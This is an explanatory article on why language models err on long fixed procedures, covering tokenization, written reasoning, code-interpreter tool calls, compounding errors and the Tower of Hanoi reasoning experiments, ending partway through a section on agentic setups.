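# How tool calls and step-by-step procedures make language models more reliable, and why models often fail to use them

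## Three ways a language model can answer a question

A large language model is the computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It answers a question by predicting what text should come next. It can give the answer at once, write out steps first, or write a program for a computer to run. The choice matters most for tasks with a fixed method, such as multiplying long numbers, counting letters or following a long sequence of moves. A model can often describe the method for such a task correctly and still give a wrong answer.

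### Tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into chunks called tokens and replaces each one with a number. A token may be a word, part of a word or a single character, and a typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026). The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks a token and adds it to the end of the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer or the text reaches a length limit. Each prediction depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written, so writing out steps can change the answer that follows.

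Because each token enters the model as a single number, the letters inside it are partly hidden. Barolo gives the best-known example: until recently, models miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which reaches them as a few chunks instead of ten letters. By November 2025 the leading models answered that question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that they still failed on some slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r.

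*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on eight downloadable models of up to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, the models counted the characters of an English word correctly 97.7% of the time when the word was a single token, and 46.2% of the time when it filled six or more. With written reasoning, these figures were 100% and 75%. Characters are harder to count in long words anyway, so the team also tested random strings of matching length, which break into smaller tokens. Across the core tasks, English and random text differed significantly in 25 comparisons, and the models did better on the random strings in 23 of them.

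Digits have the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, groups digits in threes from the left, so 4738 becomes "473" and "8" (*IGC*, 2025). The token "473" stands for 4,730 here but for 473,000 in a six-digit number, and the model has to work out which from the tokens that follow. Commas force the grouping to start from the right. In *Tokenization counts* (2024), adding them raised GPT-4's accuracy on addition from 84.4% to 98.9%. Those models are old, but Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that every frontier model they tested still became less accurate at adding two whole numbers as the numbers grew longer. They trace part of the error to misaligned digits.

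### One multiplication, three ways

Take 4,738 × 6,259, which equals 29,655,142.

In a direct answer, the model responds at once, with no written working and no tool. This is hard for multiplication because the model writes the leading digits first, and they depend on all the others. The largest partial product, 4,738 × 6,000, is 28,428,000, and only adding the smaller partial products raises the opening 28 to 29. The model has to work this out internally before it writes the first token of the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right this way, but that five-digit ones are beyond frontier models. Four-digit multiplications fall in between.

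*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) examines the cause of this failure by reverse-engineering a model that had learned to multiply. According to *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, the University of Chicago's account of this work, models with standard training scored under 1% on four-digit problems because they couldn't store intermediate results and retrieve them later.

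Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, puts the intermediate results into the text:

- 4,738 × 9 = 42,642
- 4,738 × 50 = 236,900
- 4,738 × 200 = 947,600
- 4,738 × 6,000 = 28,428,000
- Sum: 29,655,142

Each line is an easier problem than the whole, and its result stays in the text, where the model can use it when predicting later tokens. But each line is still a prediction and can be wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) shows the small model Qwen3-8B multiplying 62 by 79 by the standard school method. It wrote both partial products correctly, 558 and 4,340, but added them to get 4,858 instead of 4,898.

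Many current models write reasoning of this kind before their visible reply, and products may hide it or show only a summary. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete without written reasoning. An earlier study found that this length doubled every 182 days for models that could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it has been doubling about half as fast. Redwood concludes that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

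Someone who sees only a model's answer can't tell how the model reached it. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check from June 2026, three models got all 35 of their multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. A perfect score like this is evidence of how well a model answers directly only if the tester has turned off its hidden reasoning.

The third way uses a code interpreter, a tool that runs a program the model has written and returns its output. For this problem the program is one line, `print(4738 * 6259)`, and the output is 29655142. The computer's processor does the multiplication, so the arithmetic is exact. The model only has to write the right program and copy the result. Models are good at writing short programs. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the best success rates on HumanEval, a standard set of small programming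 problems, are above 95%. The answer can still be wrong if the model misreads the question, sets up the wrong calculation or miscopies the output.

### How a tool call works

A language model only produces text, so it needs surrounding software to run a program, search the web or open a file. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness builds the prompt, reads the model's output, runs the tools and calls the model again, in a loop. For the multiplication above, the loop goes as follows.

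1. The harness puts a description of each available tool into the prompt, next to the user's question. The description gives the tool's name, what it does and what input it takes: for instance `run_python`, which runs a Python program and returns whatever the program prints.
2. The model generates tokens as usual. If these form a call, they follow a fixed structure, such as `{"tool": "run_python", "code": "print(4738 * 6259)"}`, and the model then stops.
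3. The harness recognises the structure, takes out the program and runs it, normally in an isolated environment where it can do little damage.
4. The harness adds the output, 29655142, to the text. If the program crashed, it adds the error message.
5. The model runs again on the longer text and either writes the final answer or emits another call, which sends the loop back to step 3.

A tool call happens only if the model generates one in step 2. The harness offers the tool but doesn't check whether the question needs it. If the model's next tokens are "The answer is" instead of the opening of a call, the user gets an answer without the tool. Models often skip calls they need. Many programming interfaces have a setting that lets developers force or forbid a call, whereas a request in the prompt to "use Python" only makes a call more likely.

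### History

The main ideas date from 2021 to early 2023, and the models in those experiments are long out of date.

- Scratchpads (Maxwell Nye and colleagues, 2021) trained models to write intermediate results before the answer, on tasks such as long addition.
- Chain of thought (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models write steps, with no further training.
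- ReAct (Shunyu Yao and colleagues, 2022) alternated written reasoning with actions, such as looking something up, and fed each result back into the text.
- Program-aided language models (Luyu Gao and colleagues, 2022) had the model write its reasoning as a program and left the calculation to an interpreter.
- Program of thoughts (Wenhu Chen and colleagues, 2022) made the same split between reasoning and calculation, and applied it to financial questions as well as mathematical ones.
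- Toolformer (Timo Schick and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to insert its own calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, so that the choice of when to call became something the model learned.

### The knowing-doing gap

A model has a knowing-doing gap when it can state or recognise the right method but does not use it. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) applied the term to language models playing computer games. In NetHack, a dungeon game, models often died from eating rotten food, even though the same models correctly answered that rotten food can kill when asked in a separate conversation. They also tended to leave the dungeon soon after the start, even though they could say that leaving ends the game.

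Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models a row of buttons with unknown rewards and asked for the highest total reward, which requires trying the buttons before settling on one. The models' written rationales were correct 87% of the time. Even when the rationale was correct, 64% of the actions were greedy, meaning that the model pressed whichever button had given the best rewards so far. The models were small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the task was a game of chance rather than arithmetic, but the results show the same pattern.

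For tasks with a fixed method, the gap takes two forms. One is a failure of execution, in which the model can state the algorithm but carries it out wrongly. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the procedure correctly and used the same pair as an example, this time getting the right answer. The incorrect answer of 4,858 for 558 + 4,340 is also a failure of execution.

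The other form is a failure to call a tool that would have done the execution. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where a model's internal activity indicates that it needs a tool, but the model doesn't call one. A weaker model may need a calculator for a multiplication that a strong model always gets right without one, so the paper defines need separately for each model. It counts a tool as necessary when the model fails at least once in ten attempts without it.

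The two forms of failure need different remedies. Models would have fewer execution failures if they did arithmetic better inside the network or wrote out their steps more carefully. A code interpreter avoids most of these failures, but only if the model calls it.

### The size of the reliability gap in late 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent measure of how far models are from being dependable on easy questions. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The 18 models tested had no tools, so the results cover only direct answers and written reasoning.

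On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The stricter score requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. On that score, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

Some drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on every attempt, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

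The team kept an easy question only if at least one model in a trial panel had got it wrong, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are in everyday use. Human testers with pen and paper also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt. Nobody tested them for 16 correct attempts in a row.

Most of the remaining errors are visual. Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the consistency score for object counting by 1.9 percentage points on average, compared with 26.2 points for carrying out symbolic rules.

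Written reasoning made models much more reliable on the mathematical and algorithmic questions. GPT-6.2 Astra was consistently right on 57.2% of those question families at low effort and on 98.3% at its highest setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheaper model, went from 2.2% with no reasoning tokens, though it could still write steps in its visible reply, to 69.6% at high effort. Zhang had argued that the design of language models rules out reliable execution, and that models with written reasoning would probably share the limit. The best of these reasoning models now show little sign of it on short procedures, but the smaller ones still do. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 failures in which a model made a mistake executing a simple text procedure, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step in its reply and then gave a different final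 answer.

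## Theory: why long procedures go wrong and when a tool is worth calling

A model can get almost every step of a long procedure right and still usually reach a wrong result. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the answer. Then the probability that a procedure of n steps gives the right answer is pⁿ.

The Tower of Hanoi is a common test case. The player moves a stack of disks from one rod to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take at least 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves.

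| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,023 correct steps | Steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of finishing without an error falls to s after H = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore follow a procedure about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Raising accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it turns a probable failure at ten disks into a probable success. To finish all 1,023 moves 99% of the time, a model could make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

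A code interpreter reduces the number of steps the model has to carry out itself. To solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks, the model only has to write a program a few lines long, and the computer works out the moves.

### Objections to the formula

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied this argument to language models: if each token is wrong with probability e, a text of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that tokens are not equally important, citing a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. This is a good objection for an essay, where a poorly chosen word rarely ruins the rest, but a weaker one for a multiplication, where a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

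The error rate may also change during a procedure. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have had to be about 95.5% per turn to produce that result, well below its accuracy at the start.

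To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, makes pⁿ an overestimate. Larger models had the same problem when they answered directly. But when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong.

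But pⁿ is too low if a model notices and corrects its mistakes. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character fingerprint. This took 196 tool calls, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. If each call were 99% accurate, pⁿ would give a success rate of 14%. Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint, 21 (62%) got it right.

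That figure overstates the model's success rate, because it leaves out another 71 sessions with the same provider that ended without any fingerprint. Some of these were development runs that the researchers had aborted, so the true success rate is between 20% and 62%. The failures also clustered in a way that independent errors would not. Nearly half of the 71 sessions stopped within the first 24 calls, and seven of the long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the procedure.

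Pai and Xian also replaced the exact tools with a second copy of the model, which did the arithmetic in written reasoning. This copy often caught its own mistakes, and the software took a majority vote over three attempts at each operation. If each attempt is wrong 1% of the time, independently, then two or more of the three are wrong only 0.03% of the time, and the chance of getting all 196 steps right rises from 14% to 94%. Voting cannot correct a mistake that all three attempts share. Most of the remaining failures came from the copy that carried the numbers between calls, whose output was not put to a vote.

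*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent compounding of errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law. Long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and some puzzle results don't fit a constant error rate. But current models still do worse as tasks get longer. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The same model's score fell much less when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so part of the decline depends on the surrounding software.

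### What written steps make possible

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. A standard transformer can therefore do a longer chain of computation only by producing more tokens.

Theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input is. Transformers that answer directly can solve only problems in this class. Tracking the order of five cups through a long list of swaps is probably outside it. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one, and nobody knows how to process the whole list in a fixed number of rounds.

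Written reasoning overcomes this limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* by describing a transformer that could track the arrangement. Its most recent token records the current arrangement. Attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer use earlier tokens, retrieves the next swap from the input. The network then applies the swap and writes the new arrangement as the next token. A list of n swaps takes n + 1 tokens.

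How much a transformer gains depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

- With no written steps, it stays inside TC⁰.
- With a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n, it gains little. It still can't determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, under standard assumptions.
- With a number of steps proportional to n, it can simulate any machine that has a fixed set of states, such as the five cups.
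- With a number of steps that grows as a power of n, such as n² or n³, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The proofs also show that hard problems need long reasoning. An ordinary computer needs at most roughly n² + t² operations to simulate a transformer that reads n tokens and writes t tokens. So if a problem requires T operations, and T is much larger than n², the transformer must write at least about √T tokens.

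Merrill and Sabharwal credit Guhao Feng and colleagues (2023) with an earlier result of this kind, for one arithmetic problem that transformers probably can't solve without written steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) gives the same overall picture. Transformers can also add steps without writing text, by running the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, as *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes.

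The theorems show that written steps add power only if the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than a related class, NC¹, which is a conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified network, with numerical precision that increases with the length of the text. The idealised model never picks a wrong token, so errors don't compound. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length. For any one fixed number of swaps, a large enough network could in principle track the cups without written steps.

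The biggest gap is between what a network can express and what it learns. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that suitable weights exist, but point out that training may not find them. The limits still apply to trained models, since training can't teach a network something it can't express.

Multiplication belongs to TC⁰, so these theorems don't rule out a direct answer, but Bai and colleagues found that standard training failed to teach it even for four-digit numbers. Adding up a list of numbers is also possible in parallel, but when Sinha and colleagues asked for the total in a single direct answer, even DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, the version that writes out its reasoning, managed more than 100.

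### Tools for models with a fixed-size memory

A transformer can use everything in its text, so its working memory grows as it writes. State space models, an alternative that needs less compute, compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove in *To Infinity and Beyond* that this fixed memory makes them fail on long problems, and that the right kind of tool lets them solve those problems.

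A counting argument proves the failure. A memory of 1,000 bits can be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹. The model's answer depends only on the state of its memory when it starts writing, so it has at most one best answer for each state. Pairs of numbers with more than about 300 digits have more possible sums than that, so the model must get some of them wrong. As the numbers grow longer, it gets nearly all of them wrong. A larger memory only increases the length at which the model starts to fail. Neither written reasoning nor a single tool call helps, because the model still has to hold its notes or the tool's result in the same memory before it writes the answer.

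The limit disappears if the model can call a tool any number of times, including while it writes the answer. Malach and colleagues use a tool that stores symbols in a row of cells, with a pointer that the model can move left or right. The model only has to keep track of which stage of the procedure it is in. It reads one symbol, looks up what to do for that stage and symbol, writes a new symbol and moves the pointer. The number of stage-and-symbol pairs is finite, so once the training examples have covered the pairs that matter, the model can handle inputs of any length. The proof uses a simple learner that memorises these pairs, not the standard method of training neural networks.

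The experiments used standard training. The team generated step-by-step records of each procedure, including every tool call, and trained small models to reproduce them. The table compares Mamba, a state space model, with Pythia, a transformer, at the greatest length where each got more than 5% of problems right.

| Task | Longest in training | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-digit × 1-digit multiplication | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 79% at 20 digits |
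| n-digit × 2-digit multiplication | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 digits | 12% at 14 digits |
| Evaluating a network of AND/OR operations | 10 nodes | 98% at 1,000 nodes | 5% at 1,000 nodes |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 49% at 12 disks | 100% at 8 disks |

After training on addition with numbers of up to five digits, Mamba added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. When it was instead trained to answer directly, or with just one call to a calculator, it was perfect up to five digits but failed on much longer numbers. When it was trained to predict the contents of the external memory instead of reading them, it did badly even on short numbers.

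The Tower of Hanoi was harder because its solutions are so long. A 12-disk solution takes more than 385,000 tokens. If errors were independent, a 49% success rate at that length would require about 99.9998% accuracy per token. The 49% figure was the best of ten training runs, and the runs varied widely.

These findings apply only partly to ChatGPT and similar products. The impossibility proof doesn't cover standard transformers, whose memory grows, and the experiments used small models trained on purpose-made records of the correct procedure. The experiments are good evidence that repeated access to a tool can let a model carry out procedures far longer than those it trained on, but they don't show that a general-purpose model would choose to use the tool.

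### When a call is worth its cost

Calls take time and money, and some make the answer worse. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, apply decision theory to the choice. A model should call a tool when the expected improvement exceeds the cost. If p is the probability of a correct answer without the tool, q the probability with it, V the value of being correct and c the cost of the call, the rule is to call when

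(q − p) × V > c.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time alone and 98% of the time with a code interpreter. If a correct answer is worth $1, a call adds 18 cents of value on average, so it is worth making at any price below that. At 1 cent per call, 100 calls cost $1 and produce 18 more correct answers on average. If the model were already right 97.5% of the time alone, a call would add only half a cent of value, which is less than its price, so the model should answer without the tool.

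The rule can fail because the model has to estimate p for each question. If it is right 80% of the time but estimates 98%, it skips the call and loses 17 cents on average. The opposite error, estimating 80% when the true figure is 98%, wastes 1 cent. When a tool is cheap and dependable, underuse costs far more than overuse, so a model should call the tool when it is uncertain.

A model can easily be overconfident about long procedures. If it judged its chances of solving the ten-disk puzzle by its reliability on a single move, it might estimate 99.9%, but the compounding formula gives 36%.

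Calling the tool only on some questions can also work better than calling it every time. Suppose the model averages 80% because it always gets 80 out of 100 questions right and always gets the other 20 wrong. If it could tell them apart, it would call the tool on only those 20 and get 99.6% right, compared with 98% if it called every time.

Wu and colleagues found this kind of gap with web search, which is less dependable than a calculator. When GPT-5.5 had to describe people, places and other subjects from real chat logs, it scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. When it could choose, it searched on 32% of the questions and scored 0.85. It would have scored 0.94 if it had searched only where search turned out to help, which was on 39% of the questions. The 0.94 relies on hindsight, so no real model could be sure of reaching it.

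Searches did the most harm on questions where the model didn't need them. With search, gpt-oss-120b's answers got worse on 32% of the questions it already answered well alone and improved on 44% of the rest. A calculator seldom did harm on plain multiplications, provided the model used it properly.

The model must also estimate q, which means predicting both the tool's output and its own success in using that output. Wu and colleagues found q harder to predict than p. A model's internal activations contain some information about p. Simple classifiers that read these activations often predicted whether the model needed a tool better than the model's own statements did. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a similar classifier to control when a model calls a tool.

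## Experiments that give the model the steps

A model can fail at a long calculation because it lacks the method or because it makes mistakes while carrying the method out. Researchers can tell which by putting the correct steps in the prompt. If the model still goes wrong, it is making mistakes in carrying them out.

### Arithmetic with every step spelled out

The first experiments of this kind used school arithmetic. A written procedure for adding 487 and 256 might look like this:

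- Ones: 7 + 6 + carry 0 = 13. Write 3, carry 1.
- Tens: 8 + 5 + carry 1 = 14. Write 4, carry 1.
- Hundreds: 4 + 2 + carry 1 = 7. Write 7, carry 0.
- Read the written digits from last to first: 743.

To write each line, the model needs only the carry from the line above and one digit from each number.

Nye and colleagues trained models to write scratchpads of this kind. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-Context Learning*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2022) used algorithmic prompting, which means explaining the procedure in the prompt without changing the model.

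A model that has learned each step may still fail to carry out the whole procedure. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a small, 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 to multiply a number of four to six digits by a single digit. They split the method into four skills: multiplying two digits, adding the carry, picking out the digit at a given position, and attaching a digit to the left of the result. They trained the model on these skills first, then on 1,800 complete worked examples. For 5,847 × 2, the first step is 7 × 2 = 14, which gives a 4 and a carry of 1. The next is 4 × 2 + 1 = 9, and the final result is 11,694.

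When the same model was trained only on complete examples, it solved 13.5% of the test problems. Training it on the skills first raised this to 42.1%. That is low given that the model had performed every skill with at least 99% accuracy before the final stage. If its errors were independent and the four skills were all it needed, it should have solved about 91% of problems with a five-digit number. Most failures therefore probably came from combining the skills, for example from losing track of the position or miscopying an intermediate result. The model also tended to stop partway. Ben Slama and Armetta used software that prompted it to continue up to ten times, which may explain some of the improvement.

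### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi allows much longer tests, because a very short method generates a very long list of moves. To move n disks from the first rod to the third:

1. Move the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle rod, using this same method.
2. Move the largest disk to the third rod.
3. Move the n − 1 smaller disks on top of it, using this same method again.

If M(n) is the number of moves needed for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since one disk takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, and twenty take 1,048,575. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but doesn't change the method, so researchers can make the solution harder to execute without making the method harder to understand.

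### Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used this puzzle and three others to argue that reasoning models have basic limits. The paper drew wide press coverage and a long dispute. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the following puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, with up to 12 disks in the revised paper.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty square. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
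- **River Crossing**, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target layout.

The team mainly compared models that write long reasoning with their standard versions: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered 25 times at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and no model had tools. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the answer wrong. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest.

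On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the largest. With its reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle nearly every time, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most had plenty of tokens left.

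Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode (an informal version of a computer program) for the solution method to the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping prompts. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. They found this surprising, because following a method should take much less work than finding one.

The Tower of Hanoi result is easier to interpret than the Checker Jumping one. The models had probably learned the puzzle's famous method in training, so printing it in the prompt added little information. The lack of improvement suggests that they failed for some reason other than not knowing the method. For Checker Jumping, the pseudocode describes a search, which tries the possible moves one after another and backs up from dead ends. Writing out that search can take many more steps than the solution itself, so a failure there is weaker evidence about whether a model can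 follow a fixed list of steps.

The position of the first mistake also varied in a way that a constant error rate can't explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It failed on moves that it could make in the smaller puzzle, since the shortest solutions to both puzzles begin with the same 1,023 moves. The twelve-disk solution starts by moving the ten smallest disks to the third rod, which is the whole ten-disk puzzle.

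Solution length was also a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. The same model failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and made its first mistake as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models may have seen few of them in training.

### What the errors look like

A transcript shows how a model loses track of the disks. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model from Alibaba, a puzzle with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. After 22 moves, according to their analysis, the disks stood as follows, with the top disk last:

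- Rod A: 7, 6, 5
- Rod B: 4, 2
- Rod C: 3, 1

The model then moved disk 5 to rod C, on top of smaller disks. Its next move took disk 1 from rod B, although disk 1 was on rod C. It made about 40 more invalid moves and ended by writing that all the disks had reached rod C.

Srivastava and colleagues describe the first 22 moves as correct, but this position is not on the shortest route, where disk 5 leaves rod A at move 16. The model had probably left that route before its first illegal move.

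The reasoning version of the same model got further. At move 90 it stopped to check whether its route was the shortest, explored three alternatives over 2,400 tokens, and then resumed with the disks in the wrong places. Its earlier moves may also have been wrong, because the printed position still had the largest disk on rod A, and that disk should have moved at move 64.

In failed answers from reasoning models, 87.6% of attempts at self-correction introduced a new error. This figure makes self-correction look worse than it is, because the sample left out every answer that a correction had fixed.

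In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) distinguished choosing the wrong move from choosing the right move but then writing down the wrong board. The mistakes made by OpenAI's o4-mini were mostly wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi and mostly wrong boards in Checker Jumping. A typical slip was to leave one red checker out of a long row, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The Tower of Hanoi disks are easier to copy because each has its own number, and Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent many of these slips.

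### The dispute over output length

The best-known reply to Apple, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared the same month. Lawsen argued that the experiments measured how much text models would write and showed little about their reasoning. He credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing and later called the comment partly a joke.

One of its criticisms was plainly right. Apple had tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, and had counted the models' answers as failures. The revised version of Apple's paper leaves those puzzles out.

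The argument about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token budget can hold the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not the 8,191 of a 13-disk one. Many models were already failing at eight disks, where a solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the comment put the limit much lower because it assumed that models would rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. It also stated 5 tokens per move but used 10 in its formula. The current version acknowledges both errors.

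Lawsen then argued that models cut their answers short because they treat long lists as impractical, citing an answer in which the model described the pattern and stopped to avoid writing too much. This could explain incomplete answers, but not illegal moves near the start. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen gives no exact figure and ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the models that had failed on much shorter lists in Apple's tests. A model that can write the program can produce the method, so when it fails to list the moves,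 the failure is in carrying out the steps.

Critics had objected that random sampling causes the failures in long answers. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded by testing DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes the software pick the most probable token every time. The model failed completely at eight disks, slightly earlier than with normal sampling, where it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and failed completely at nine. Random sampling is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but errors could still compound over a long answer, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

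They gave two reasons for barring tools. The first was that programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so a model could reproduce one without working anything out. They compared the situation to a mathematics exam, where software could do the integration but the teacher wants to know whether the student can. The second was that a model must reason reliably by itself before it can be trusted to write complex code or coordinate tools. The exam comparison is a fair defence of the experiment, but the second reason is less convincing for puzzles like these, because a model can write a correct program without being able to carry out the steps itself.

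### Shorter stretches and single moves

If long answers cause the failures, dividing the puzzle into short requests should help. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the model for a fixed number of moves, then put the resulting position into a new prompt and asked for the next few. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, and the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up.

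This is good evidence that output length isn't the whole explanation, but dividing the puzzle also makes it harder in another way. A model given a position from the middle of the game has to work out which part of the procedure comes next, whereas a model writing the whole solution can continue the pattern it has started. The team used Apple's prompts with minor changes and apparently didn't add a rule for choosing the next move.

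The same team had two copies of the model take turns and share a record of the moves. The pair did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials, they made only legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without reaching the goal.

Gemini did much better on River Crossing once the team removed the impossible puzzles. It solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The solution is long but manageable because it repeats one simple loop, in which two pairs cross and one pair rows back. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has a much shorter solution but no such simple loop.

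In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues went further and had software track the board. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time through a tool call. The software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the model could see all its earlier moves. This is much weaker help than a code interpreter, because the model still has to choose every move.

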